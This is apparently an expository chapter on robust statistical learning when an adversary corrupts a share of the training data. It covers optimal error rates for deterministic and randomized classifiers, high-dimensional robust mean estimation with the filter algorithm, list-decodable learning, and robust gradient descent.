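Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 machines run at exactly 82 degrees and that no others run between 80 and 84. The true cut-off could be 80, in which case all 200 are faulty, or 84, in which case all 200 are sound. An adversary that may change 10 percent of the labels marks 100 of these machines as "sound" in the first case and 100 as "faulty" in the second. Either way, the data contain 100 "faulty" and 100 "sound" records at 82 degrees, and all the other records are the same in both cases.

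| Prediction at 82 degrees | Error if the cut-off is 80 | Error if the cut-off is 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "faulty" | 0% | 20% |
| Always "sound" | 20% | 0% |
| A fair coin for each prediction | 10% | 10% |

Every deterministic rule errs on 20 percent of the machines in one of the two worlds, which is twice the share that the adversary controls. The coin errs on 10 percent in both, but only if the learner tosses it again for each prediction. A learner that tosses it once during training and then outputs a fixed rule has an error of 20 percent in half of its training runs, but a PAC guarantee allows such failures only with the small probability δ.

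### The limit for malicious noise

A malicious adversary cannot choose which records to corrupt, so the calculation changes slightly. Take two rules that differ on a single input x*, and let x* have probability ε under the true distribution. (Here ε is the whole error that the learner aims for.) Honest copies of x* arrive at rate (1 − η)ε. The adversary turns every record that it controls into a copy of x* with the wrong label, and these arrive at rate η. The two labels are equally common at x* when

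(1 − η)ε = η, which means η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this noise rate the two worlds produce identical data. A deterministic hypothesis assigns only one label to x*, so in one of the worlds its error is ε with probability at least one half. If the noise rate is higher, the adversary can use its extra turns to supply uncorrupted records, and the argument still holds. Therefore, no learner that outputs deterministic hypotheses can guarantee an error below ε once the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Michael Kearns and Ming Li published this limit in 1993. Such a learner needs a noise rate below 9.1 percent to guarantee 90 percent accuracy, and below 0.99 percent to guarantee 99 percent accuracy.

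The lowest error that can be guaranteed is η/(1 − η), and ERM reaches it. ERM picks a rule that contradicts as few records as possible. The true rule contradicts only forged records, which make up a share η of the sample, so the rule ERM picks contradicts at most that share. In the worst case, all its mistakes fall on the honest records, which make up a share 1 − η of the sample, so its error rate on them is at most η/(1 − η). Coin flips decided which records stayed honest, so the honest records are still a fair sample of the machines, and the rule's error on new machines is about the same.

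### Why ERM pays twice under strong contamination

If an adversary chooses which share η of the records to replace, the honest records that remain are no longer a fair sample. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, trace ERM's error of up to 2η to two sources. ERM may be wrong about honest records that remain, up to a share η, because an equal number of forged records match its mistake. It may also be wrong about every record the adversary removed, another share η, because those records are no longer in the data.

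In the earlier factory example, the adversary replaced all the records in a band of 100 machines, and ERM was wrong about one machine in ten. The adversary does more damage by attacking a wider band. If 198 machines run between 80 and 84 degrees, the adversary can replace 100 of their records with forged "sound" ones just under 84 degrees, leaving 98 honest records in the band. A cut-off of 84 then misclassifies 98 records and the true cut-off misclassifies 100, so ERM picks 84 and is wrong about 19.8 percent of machines.

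Agnostic noise gives the same bound for a simpler reason. The true rule and the rule ERM chooses each disagree with at most a share η of the labels, so they can disagree with each other on up to 2η of the inputs. Some theorems measure error against the corrupted labels instead of the true rule. Their bound for ERM is only about η, but this is not a stronger guarantee.

The example with 200 machines at 82 degrees shows that no deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η under either model. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz proved this in 2002, in the paper that introduced nasty noise. ERM is therefore optimal among methods that output a deterministic hypothesis, under malicious noise, agnostic noise and strong contamination.

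### What coin tosses can save

In the 1990s Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that, under malicious noise, the error of a randomized hypothesis cannot fall below half of η/(1 − η), the error achieved by flipping a fair coin at x*. They could approach that value only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η) and asked whether anyone could do better. Blanc (2026) answered the question in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* and found the best possible rates for the other adversarial models.

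| Model | Best deterministic hypothesis | Best randomized hypothesis | Both, with η at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Strong contamination, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Strong contamination, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Agnostic noise | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

The excess error ε is added to each rate. For a class of VC dimension d, the first three randomized results need a number of records proportional to d/ε², and the last needs about d/ε⁴. Under strong contamination with an unknown distribution, the 3η/2 bound stops being useful when η reaches one third, because the bound is then one half, the same error as tossing a coin for every machine.

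### A condition for every candidate rule

Blanc's learner for malicious noise rests on one inequality. Write labels y as 1 for "faulty" and −1 for "sound", and let h̄(x) be the average prediction at x, so that 0 means a fair coin. For each rule c in the class, the loss of h̄ is the average over all records of

c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

If a record's label agrees with c, this expression equals 2 − 2h̄(x)y, which is four times the probability that the randomized hypothesis contradicts the label. If the label contradicts c, it equals −2. The average is therefore zero or less exactly when

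expected mistakes on records that agree with c ≤ ½ × number of records that contradict c.

If c is the true rule, only forged records contradict it, and they make up a share η of the sample. The hypothesis then misclassifies honest records that make up at most η/2 of the sample. Dividing by the honest share, 1 − η, gives an error rate on honest records of at most half of η/(1 − η), matching the table.

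The learner does not know which rule is true, so it looks for a hypothesis that meets the condition for every candidate rule. With 100 "faulty" and 100 "sound" records at 82 degrees, 100 records contradict each of the two cut-offs, so the hypothesis may make at most 50 mistakes for each. The fair coin meets both limits, with exactly 50 expected mistakes for each cut-off, while a fixed label makes none for one but exceeds the limit for the other with 100.

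To prove that such a hypothesis always exists, Blanc treats the search as a game in which the learner picks a hypothesis and an opponent picks the rule c with the largest loss. The loss is linear in both choices, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the learner has a good reply to every mixture of rules the opponent could announce in advance, then a single randomized hypothesis is good against every rule.

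Replying to a known mixture is much easier. Let t be the weighted average of the rules' labels at an input. Any prediction h̄ between 2t/(1 + t) and 2t/(1 − t) keeps the loss at or below zero for any recorded label. For example, if rules with 60 percent of the weight call a machine faulty, t is 0.2 and the hypothesis should predict "faulty" with a probability between 67 and 75 percent, so it has to favor the majority label more strongly than the vote does.

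A majority vote among a few rules drawn from the mixture has this effect. Blanc uses a vote of seven rules with probability 16/19 and a single rule otherwise, which gives 69 percent in the example. Seven is the smallest number of rules whose vote favors the more common answer strongly enough when the mixture is almost evenly split. The number has to be small because votes among many rules form a richer class, but votes of seven increase the VC dimension by only a constant factor.

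The votes are necessary because choosing at random among the original rules is not good enough. Suppose a factory has ten equally common types of machine, exactly one type is faulty, and the class contains ten rules, each naming a different type as the faulty one. An adversary who controls 10 percent of the labels can mark every machine as sound. The hypothesis "all machines are sound" is wrong about 10 percent of them. It is not in the class, but it is the majority vote of any three of the ten rules. Any random choice among the rules has an error of at least 18 percent for at least one possible faulty type.

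The learner can find its hypothesis with an ERM oracle, a subroutine that performs ERM on any dataset. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary rule. In each round it uses the oracle to find the rule whose condition the current hypothesis violates most, and gives that rule more weight in the mixture. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, the hypothesis meets every condition to within ε. The algorithm does not need η as an input, unlike the many algorithms that require an upper bound on the noise rate.

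### Why one learner cannot be optimal everywhere

For agnostic noise, the hypothesis must instead disagree with each rule no more often than the labels do. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the hypothesis has an error of at most η. Blanc shows that this requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness. A multiaccurate predictor's average prediction is neither too high nor too low for any group that the rules in the class can describe.

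The two conditions can conflict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 records are at 82 degrees, 200 of them labeled "faulty" and 100 labeled "sound". One explanation is 10 percent malicious noise, where all machines at 82 degrees are faulty and the 100 "sound" records are forged. Machines at 82 degrees then make up 200 of the 900 honest records, or 22.2 percent, and the optimal error is 5.6 percent. To achieve it, the hypothesis must predict "faulty" for machines at 82 degrees at least three quarters of the time. The other explanation is 20 percent agnostic noise, where all 300 machines are sound and 200 of them were relabeled. To keep the error at 20 percent, the hypothesis must predict "faulty" for these machines at most two thirds of the time.

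No learner is optimal both when the adversary can forge whole records and when it can change only labels, so an optimal learner has to assume one or the other. Deterministic rules differ in this respect, because ERM is universally optimal among them. A user who cannot decide between the models can still choose the malicious-noise learner, whose error is at most 3η/2 under either strong contamination or agnostic noise. This is better than any deterministic rule can guarantee in either case.

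### What clean inputs are worth

The bound of 3η/2 follows from the condition above. Under strong contamination, the hypothesis's mistakes on the remaining uncorrupted records still contribute at most η/2 to the error. The hypothesis may also be wrong about every record the adversary removed, which adds η.

Blanc's matching lower bound shows that the second loss is unavoidable if the learner does not know which inputs to expect. For example, a factory might have 1,000 types of machine, where knowing the status of one type doesn't help predict the status of another. Pumps are about 10 percent of the machines, fans are 10 percent, and the other 998 types share the rest evenly. The adversary removes nearly all the fan records, leaving only as many as a rare type would have, and gives those the wrong label. It replaces the removed records with forged pump records that also have the wrong label.

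Pumps now make up 20 percent of the learner's records, half of them labeled "faulty" and half "sound". Guessing at random on pumps adds 5 percentage points to its error rate. The records also include 999 rare types with consistent labels, but the labels for one of these types, the fans, are wrong. The learner cannot tell which type is mislabeled, and guessing at random on all the rare types would produce far more error than trusting their labels. It therefore gets the fans wrong, which adds another 10 percentage points. The total error is 15 percent, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

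If the learner also has a trustworthy, unlabeled list of the factory's machines, it can see that fans are common although they hardly appear in the data, so it can toss a coin for them as well. Its error falls to 5 percent for pumps plus 5 percent for fans, or η in total. Blanc proves that a clean unlabeled sample of about d/ε⁴ inputs is enough for this in general. Unlabeled examples are usually valuable because they are cheap, but when the adversary cannot alter them, they also lower an error that more labeled records from the same corrupt source would not.

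### Reaching the rate η with an ERM oracle

The proof for known distributions uses a corruption certificate, a lower bound on the share of records that an adversary must have altered if a given rule c is the true one. Two kinds of evidence count toward it: labels that contradict c, and a surplus of some kind of input compared with the clean reference sample. In simplified form, where F is a set of inputs from a suitable collection,

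certificate(c) = max over F of (share of records that contradict c or lie in F) − (share of the reference sample in F).

Suppose 4 percent of the records contradict c. Another 12 percent agree with c but come from machines above 95 degrees, which make up only 6 percent of the reference sample. If c is true, the adversary must have altered at least 4 + 12 − 6 = 10 percent of the records. Counting only the contradictory labels would give a minimum of 4 percent, and counting only the surplus of records from hot machines would give 6 percent.

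The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose disagreement with each rule c is no larger than the certificate for c. The certificate for the true rule exceeds η by at most a small sampling error, so the hypothesis has error at most about η. Blanc proved that such a hypothesis exists but found no efficient way to compute it, even with an ERM oracle. The condition for each rule involves a search for the best F, which makes the optimization much harder than for malicious noise.

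Klivans and colleagues solved the problem in September 2026 with online optimization, a family of methods for making repeated decisions when the objective changes from round to round. In every round their algorithm has a weighting of the rules. From this weighting it computes a majority vote h and a particular F for each rule, and it scores every rule c by

score(c) = disagreement between h and c − certificate for c computed with that F.

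A high score means that h disagrees with c more than the evidence against c permits. The algorithm then uses one call to the ERM oracle to shift weight toward rules that have scored highly so far.

A lemma by Blanc ensures that the average score under the current weighting is never much above zero. Online optimization ensures that no fixed rule has a much higher total score over all the rounds than the changing weightings. Together they imply that every fixed rule has an average score close to zero or below, including the true rule, which the algorithm never identifies. For each prediction, the final hypothesis picks a round at random and uses that round's vote. Its error is at most η + ε.

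The number of oracle calls is polynomial, growing as 1/ε⁴, but the published algorithm runs (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for an excess error of 5 percent. The constants come from the proof, and a tuned version might need far fewer rounds. The oracle itself is also hard to implement, since ERM is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. Klivans and colleagues avoid the oracle for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well. For now, the main result is theoretical: finding the optimal hypothesis is not fundamentally harder than ERM.

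### What a coin-tossing rule is worth

The coin gives the learner no new knowledge about the 200 machines at 82 degrees. Someone who considers the two worlds equally likely expects an error of 10 percent whether the learner uses the coin or either fixed label. The coin only removes the risk that the error is 20 percent. This helps if the harm from a bad outcome is greater than the benefit from a good one, or if an adversary can anticipate which label the learner will choose.

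The coin's probabilities are often more useful than the predictions made by tossing it. A probability near 50 percent marks an input on which the data conflict, and a factory could send a technician to inspect such machines. When a single input makes up 20 percent of the data, one reliable inspection resolves the conflict for all of that data. However, the malicious-noise learner's probabilities do not estimate how likely a fault is, because the learner is designed to exaggerate the majority label's share.

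The learner needs real randomness only when a single input is frequent. If the 200 machines had 200 different temperatures between 80 and 84 degrees, the learner could toss a coin once for each temperature and use the results as a fixed rule. About half of the predictions would be wrong in either world, so the error would again be near 10 percent. Blanc proves that if no input has a probability above p, fixing the coin tosses in advance increases the error by at most a constant times √(p ln(1/δ)), except with probability δ. If p is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, the square root is about 0.2 percentage points.

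The lower bound of 2η for deterministic rules therefore matters mainly for data with few distinct inputs, such as questionnaires with a handful of yes-or-no answers. Photographs and long texts rarely repeat exactly, so a deterministic rule can come close to the randomized rates on them. Such a rule may be hard to justify to the people its predictions affect, because it may call a machine at 82.1 degrees faulty and one at 82.2 degrees sound only because of an earlier coin toss.

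### Fast learners and the choice of records

If computing time is unlimited, the strong adversary's freedom to choose which records to alter changes the error only by a constant factor. Blanc and colleagues asked in 2025 whether this is also true for polynomial-time learners. The answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every input distribution.

For learners that do, the two models are nearly equivalent. Any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner with error about τ(1 − η) + η under strong contamination. Setting τ to η/(1 − η) gives an error of 2η, and halving this τ gives 3η/2. These are the best rates in the table, so Blanc's lower bound also shows that no better general conversion is possible.

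If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between malicious noise and strong contamination can be arbitrarily large. This result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography is based on them. Under this assumption, for any ratio, such as 1,000, there is a class of rules and a noise rate η such that a polynomial-time algorithm learns the class accurately under malicious noise at rate η, but no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under strong contamination at rate η/1,000. The classes in the proof are artificial, built from codes and pseudorandom functions, so the result does not suggest that ordinary classifiers fail in this way. But it shows that a guarantee for randomly placed corruption may not hold against an attacker who chooses which records to corrupt, even if the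 attacker corrupts far fewer of them.

Many natural algorithms are safe from this. Blanc and colleagues consider algorithms whose output stays the same when someone adds two records with the same input and opposite labels. ERM is an example, because such a pair adds one mistake to every rule. If an algorithm of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists that tolerates strong contamination at any rate below η/2. The rate is halved because a malicious adversary can imitate one replacement with two forged records, one that cancels the honest record by repeating its input with the opposite label and one that serves as the new record.

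Practitioners routinely train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out data, to reduce the chance of ending up with a failed training run. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the entire dataset and can coordinate the corruption of the training and held-out parts, so the usual argument for this procedure no longer holds. Blanc and colleagues prove that a more careful procedure can still reduce the failure probability to any δ, and that the number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

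### Correct examples that do harm

An adversary can slow some learners' improvement just by adding correctly labeled examples. Larsen and colleagues study an adversary that knows the true rule and the input distribution. It sees the n clean inputs, then adds as many others as it likes, all with correct labels. The learner gets the whole collection in random order. Because the adversary can neither remove a clean record nor change a label, more data still push ERM's error toward zero, but the excess error ε can fall more slowly as n grows.

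Without an adversary, the best learners have an expected error proportional to d/n. ERM can be slightly worse, at d log(n/d)/n, but it keeps this rate however many inputs the adversary adds. The true rule fits all the records, so ERM also outputs a rule that fits all of them. That rule fits the n clean records in particular, so the usual analysis of those records applies.

The learners that beat ERM on clean data lose their advantage. Some of them train several rules on different parts of the sample and let the rules vote, which works because the rules tend to make different mistakes. The adversary can make those mistakes coincide. In an example by Larsen and colleagues, the clean sample misses d of the possible inputs, and the adversary adds copies of a special input that identifies exactly those d. Each copy is correctly labeled, but the only rules consistent with it and the rest of the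 data are the true rule and rules that are wrong on all d missing inputs. If most parts of the sample contain a copy, most of the rules can make the same mistakes, and the error rises to ERM's rate. For the best-known voting methods, the number of copies needed does not grow with the sample size.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm fares much worse. To label a new input, it considers every labeling of the sample and the new input that the class allows. It then chooses between those that match the known labels in a way that limits the mistakes it would make if each record in turn were the unlabeled one. Its guarantee of d/(n + 1) assumes that the new input was equally likely to be any record in the sample. Inputs that an adversary chooses after seeing the sample violate this assumption. Larsen and colleagues show that n such inputs can force an expected error of one quarter, even for a class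 of VC dimension one. The algorithm keeps its guarantee if the adversary has to choose its additions before seeing the clean inputs.

A similar dependence can arise without an adversary, for example when a team inspects its first batch of data and then collects more examples to fill the gaps. The theorems do not show that this usually does harm, because the damaging inputs come from classes designed for the purpose, and on these classes a simple vote among all the rules makes no mistakes. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether some learner can always achieve an error of order d/n when an adversary adds correct examples. If none can, the best achievable error still exceeds d/n by at most a factor of order log(n/d), and log(n/d) is about 7 for 10,000 clean records and a VC dimension of 10.

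## How can averages be estimated when part of a high-dimensional dataset is false?

When an adversary corrupts the data, the lowest achievable error of a classification rule depends on η and not on the number of measurements per record. But when simple robust methods estimate an average, their error grows with that number. Many training procedures compute an average at every step, so a way to protect averages from corruption can also protect other kinds of learning.

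When each data point is a single number, the median is enough. For a large sample from a bell curve (Gaussian) and a small η, the University of Washington bound given earlier limits the median's error to about √(2π)·ησ, or 2.5ησ, so one percent of false readings can move the median by about 0.025 standard deviations. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because two bell curves whose means are 5ησ apart have a total variation distance of about 2η. An adversary can make data from either one look the same, so any estimate is off by at least 2.5ησ for one of them.

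If every machine in the factory sends 10,000 vibration measurements instead of one temperature, each record is a point in d = 10,000 dimensions, and so is the mean. The error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from the true mean.

### Why distance does not expose false records

Suppose each clean record contains 10,000 measurements that vary independently around their means, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between a clean record and the true mean is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average 1, so the distance is close to √10,000, or 100. More than 99 percent of clean records lie between 98 and 102 units from the true mean.

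Deleting every record more than about 100 from the mean removes crude forgeries. But the adversary can place 1 percent of the records at about that distance, all in nearly the same direction. No distance test separates them from honest records, and together they move the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is as large as the standard deviation along any one direction. In d dimensions, a fraction η of false records placed this way shifts the average by η√d.

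Taking the median of each measurement separately does no better. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* describes an adversary who plants records that are far too high in every measurement. When the fraction of false records, η, is 1 percent, each median rises by only about 0.013, but across 10,000 measurements these errors combine to a distance of 0.013 × √10,000, or about 1.3.

John Tukey proposed a better generalization of the median, a point such that any flat cut through it leaves about half of the records on each side. For Gaussian data its error is of order η in any number of dimensions. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the number of directions a direct search must check grows exponentially with d. In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and five colleagues published the first fast algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. In the same year Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and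 Santosh Vempala published a fast algorithm whose error grows only with the square root of log d.

### Variance exposes records that act together

These algorithms try to find only the false records that noticeably shift the average. If the adversary places its records in random directions, their effects mostly cancel. Among a million records, 10,000 planted ones at distance 100 would then move the average by about 0.01, while ordinary sampling error is about √(d/n), or 0.1.

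Planted records can move the average far only if they are displaced in a common direction, which raises the variance along it. A share η of records displaced by a distance a moves the average by ηa and adds about ηa² to the variance, so a shift of size s adds about s²/η. In the example, the variance along the adversary's direction rises from 1 to about 100. Splitting the planted records among several perpendicular directions lowers the variance along each, but also lowers the total shift.

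A short lemma makes this precise. Let Z and Y be two random quantities whose distributions are at most η apart in total variation distance and whose variances are at most σ². Then their means differ by at most

Δ ≤ 2σ√(η/(1 − η)).

For the proof, pair Z with Y so that they are equal except with probability η, which their total variation distance allows. Only the unequal pairs contribute to the difference in means, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their contribution:

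Δ = |E[(Z − Y) · 1(Z ≠ Y)]| ≤ √E[(Z − Y)²] · √η.

The variance of Z − Y is at most (σ + σ)² = 4σ², so E[(Z − Y)²] is at most 4σ² + Δ². Substituting this gives Δ² ≤ η(4σ² + Δ²), and solving for Δ gives the bound. Hopkins and colleagues call this result the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation. Their proof sketch omits the Δ² on the right side of the inequality, which changes only the constant.

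When η is 1 percent, the two means are at most 0.2σ apart. This bound holds in every direction, including the one from one mean to the other, so it does not depend on the dimension d.

If the clean data has variance at most σ² in every direction, the learner can in principle estimate its average by taking the average of any dataset that meets the same bound and agrees with the received one on a share 1 − η of the records. The clean dataset meets both conditions, up to sampling error. Any dataset the learner finds differs from the clean one in at most a share 2η of the records, so by the lemma their averages are close. But searching for such a dataset by trying every subset of the records takes exponential time.

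### The filter algorithm

The filter gets a similar result quickly by deleting suspicious records in rounds. One common version, for clean data with variance 1 in every direction, works as follows.

1. Compute the average of the current records and their covariance matrix, from which one can read off the variance along any direction.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
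3. If this variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly have, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the average along v. Among the share η of records with the highest scores, delete each with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Return to step 1.

In the example with a million records, the planted records score about 99² = 9,801, while hardly any honest record scores above 40. The first round deletes nearly all the planted records, and the second finds nothing unusual and stops.

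A more careful adversary moves its records closer to the mean, so that their scores overlap with those of honest records. The filter then deletes honest records too, and proving that it does not delete too many relies on a property of the clean sample called stability. A sample is stable with radius r if deleting any share η of its records leaves the average within r of the true mean and the variance in every direction within r²/η of 1.

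Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane prove in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that whenever the largest variance exceeds 1 + 8r²/η, honest records hold at most half of the total score in step 4. Each round therefore deletes, on average, at least as many planted records as honest ones. They then count the honest records missing from the current dataset plus the planted ones still in it. This count starts at 2ηn and does not grow on average. Since it cannot be negative, the probability that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most one third. So with probability at least two thirds, the filter keeps at least a share 1 − 6η of the honest sample, and its final average is off by a distance of order r. The process must end because every round deletes the record with the highest score.

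A deterministic variant reduces the weights of high-scoring records instead of randomly deleting them. In practice, random deletion is often faster because it removes many records at once, and it usually needs only a few rounds on real datasets.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyze four ways of updating the weights, each of which computes one top eigenvector per step. Their guarantees hold if the share of weight that the algorithm may remove, which must be slightly larger than η, is below one third. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had shown that when this share is one third or more, a method that improves the weights step by step can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best solution, so the limit is not just a weakness of the proof. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in numerical experiments with all four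 methods.

### How small the error can be

The stability radius r depends on how much the extreme values of the clean data contribute to its average. For a bell curve, they contribute little. Deleting the highest 1 percent of values lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, and deleting the 1 percent of values farthest from the average lowers the variance by about 7.5 percent, so r is roughly 0.03. If the only assumption is that the variance is bounded, 1 percent of the values can account for 0.1 standard deviations of the average.

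The table gives the error that remains however large the sample is, leaving out constant factors. In all rows the variance is at most 1 in every direction.

| Clean data | Adversary | Lowest possible error | Error of efficient algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further assumed | Strong contamination | √η | √η |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | Strong contamination | η^(3/4) | η^(3/4) |
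| Known covariance, tails no heavier than a bell curve's | Strong contamination | η√log(1/η) | η√log(1/η) |
| Gaussian, known covariance | Strong contamination | η | η√log(1/η) |
| Gaussian, known covariance | Can add records but not remove any | η | η |

An example shows why the √η in the first row is unavoidable. Suppose that in one factory just under 1 percent of machines report 10 and the rest report 0, so the mean is about 0.1 and the variance is about 1. In a second factory, the same share report −10 and the rest report 0. An adversary who controls 1 percent of the records can change all the nonzero values to 0 in both factories. The learner sees only zeros and cannot tell whether the true mean is about 0.1 or −0.1.

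Only the fourth row has a gap between what is possible and what efficient algorithms achieve. Hopkins and colleagues state that an efficient algorithm reaches error of order η for Gaussians under strong contamination, and they treat this model and Huber's as the same. Diakonikolas and Kane distinguish the two models in their survey, where efficient algorithms reach order η only if the adversary cannot remove honest records, and order η√log(1/η) under strong contamination.

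An adversary who can remove records can shift the average without raising the variance. Along some direction, the adversary replaces the highest 1 percent of values with values about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. The average falls by about 0.054, but the variance remains 1 because the planted values add back the variance lost by removing the highest ones. The median along that direction would move by only 0.025, but the covariance matrix can't be used to find that direction. An adversary who can only add records must keep them within about one standard deviation of the mean to leave the variance unchanged, which moves the average by only 0.01. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor. At η = 1 percent, this factor is only about 2.1, so it matters more for theory than for most applications.

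The error can be larger when the covariance of the clean data is unknown, because the filter needs a known value to tell whether variance is excessive. If the clean data have light tails but an unknown covariance matrix Σ, a direction with unusually high variance may be natural, and filtering and reweighting methods guarantee only an error of order √(η‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. For Gaussian data, this problem can be avoided by estimating the covariance first. The covariance of centered data is an average of the products of every pair of measurements in a record, so a filter can estimate it too. The filter starts with twice the covariance of the corrupted data, which is a safe upper bound because false records can increase variance a great deal but cannot reduce it by much. Each round uses the current bound to obtain a tighter one.

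The number of records these guarantees require depends on the accuracy sought. Stability with radius √η requires about d/η records, which is a million in the factory example, and the Gaussian rate requires about d/η², or 100 million. Clean data would require about as many for the same accuracy, because the average of n clean records is off by about √(d/n). An error of 0.1 therefore takes a million clean records, and an error of 0.01 takes 100 million.

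The dimension d can also overstate the difficulty. The methods analyzed by Oliveira and colleagues have, up to constants and with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of

√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ log(3/δ)/n) + min over p of ν_p η^(1 − 1/p),

provided that the covariance is known or is the same in every direction. The first two terms are the excess error, which shrinks with the sample. In the first, tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the measurements, so measurements that barely vary add almost nothing, however many there are. The third term is f(η). Here ν_p measures the size of the data's p-th moments, which are larger for heavier tails, and the algorithm automatically gets the benefit of the best p without knowing how heavy the tails are.

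### When nearly half the data is false

Most of these results treat η as a small constant. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, work out what happens for Gaussian data as η approaches one half, with no limit on computing time. Up to constants, the lowest possible squared error is the larger of

σ²d/(n(1 − 2η)) and σ²η² log(e/(1 − 2η)).

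The first term is the usual sampling error, but with n(1 − 2η) records instead of n. At η = 49 percent, this term is as large for a million records as it would be for 20,000 clean ones. In the proof, the adversary picks a second mean that fits 20,000 of the honest records as well as the true mean does. It then forges 490,000 records around the second mean, which support it exactly as strongly as the remaining 490,000 honest records support the true mean.

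The second term grows very slowly as the share of false records rises. Its square root is about 1.1σ when 49 percent of the records are false and 1.5σ when 49.99 percent are. With enough records, an estimate can therefore stay within a distance of order σ of the truth even when nearly half the records are false.

### Adversaries that commit in advance

The adversary in strong contamination is adaptive and sees the sample before choosing its corruptions, while an oblivious adversary must choose them beforehand. Blanc and Valiant's method, described earlier, neutralizes the adaptive adversary's advantage by using a larger sample. They also show that the larger sample is sometimes necessary.

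One example is estimating how many different values a dataset could contain when all of them are equally likely. If a manufacturer uses a million serial numbers, 5,000 random records contain about 12 pairs with the same number. With 250,000 serial numbers, they contain about 50 such pairs, so counting repeats gives a good estimate. An adaptive adversary who may delete 1 percent of the records can delete one from each pair, which makes the pool of serial numbers look far larger than it is. An oblivious adversary cannot do this because it does not know which numbers will repeat. With m possible values, a sample of about √m records is enough against the oblivious adversary, but the learner needs about m records against the adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

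A similar gap exists for mean testing, where the learner only has to decide whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero or at least a certain distance from it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) proves that testing can take fewer records against an oblivious adversary than against an adaptive one, but gives strong evidence that this advantage disappears for efficient algorithms. Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction on an infinite domain in which finitely many records are enough if the adversary adds its records obliviously, but no finite number is enough if it adds them adaptively.

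Which of the two adversaries we assume matters much less when estimating an average. The filter's guarantee already holds against an adversary who sees the whole sample, and in the Gaussian case, being able to remove records makes more difference than seeing them in advance.

### When most of the data is false

When half or more of the records are false, no algorithm can guarantee a single good answer. Suppose only a quarter of the records are honest. The adversary can fill the other three quarters with three copies of the honest distribution, each around a different mean, so that the learner can't tell which of the four groups is real. But the learner can still report all four means, one of which will be right.

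Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved that a short list is possible in general. Let α be the share of honest records, and let their variance be at most σ² in every direction. Given at least d/α records, their algorithm returns a list of order 1/α candidate means, and with high probability at least one is within a distance of order

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. Theorists call this list-decodable learning, after a similar idea in the theory of error-correcting codes. If α is 10 percent, the error is about 5.5σ times a constant. This is a weak guarantee for one measurement, but with 10,000 measurements an individual honest record lies about 100σ from the mean.

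The method works because a false record that resembles the genuine ones does little harm, and one that differs from them can be detected unless enough other records resemble it. The algorithm first gives every record its own estimate of the mean, with a penalty that keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipse. If the ellipse is still too large, the algorithm tests each record by replacing its estimate with a weighted average of other records' estimates. No single weight may exceed 2/(αn), so the average has to draw on at least αn/2 records. A genuine record still fits almost as well after the replacement, because there are αn genuine records to draw on. A record with too few similar ones fits much worse, and the algorithm reduces its influence. Further rounds split the remaining records into clusters and give one candidate mean for each.

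A longer list of candidate means can include a more accurate one. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that for Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, some list of size exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) contains a mean within ε of the truth, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. If α is 10 percent and the unstated constant is taken as 1, this size grows from about 200 entries for an error of 1 to more than a billion for an error of one half.

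Choosing from the list requires some trusted data. Charikar and colleagues estimate that about log m verified records are enough to choose among m candidates, because each record can settle a comparison between two of them. Along the line joining two candidates, a verified record deviates from the true mean by only about σ, so if the candidates are many standard deviations apart, the record will almost certainly be closer to the better one. More verified records reduce the chance of a mistake in any of the comparisons. A factory that cannot verify most of its data could therefore have engineers check a handful of machines and still benefit from the rest of the records.

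Conversely, a method that works with k verified records can be used without any. The learner draws random groups of k records from the untrusted data and runs the method on each group as if it were verified, which gives one candidate answer per group. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, about α^k of the groups contain only genuine records, so on the order of (1/α)^k groups are enough to produce a good candidate. With 10 percent genuine data and k = 3, this means about 1,000 candidates.

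### From averages to trained models

Each step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the average of the records' gradients. A single false record with a huge gradient can ruin that average. The remedy is to treat the gradients as a dataset, with one dimension for each parameter, and estimate their mean robustly.

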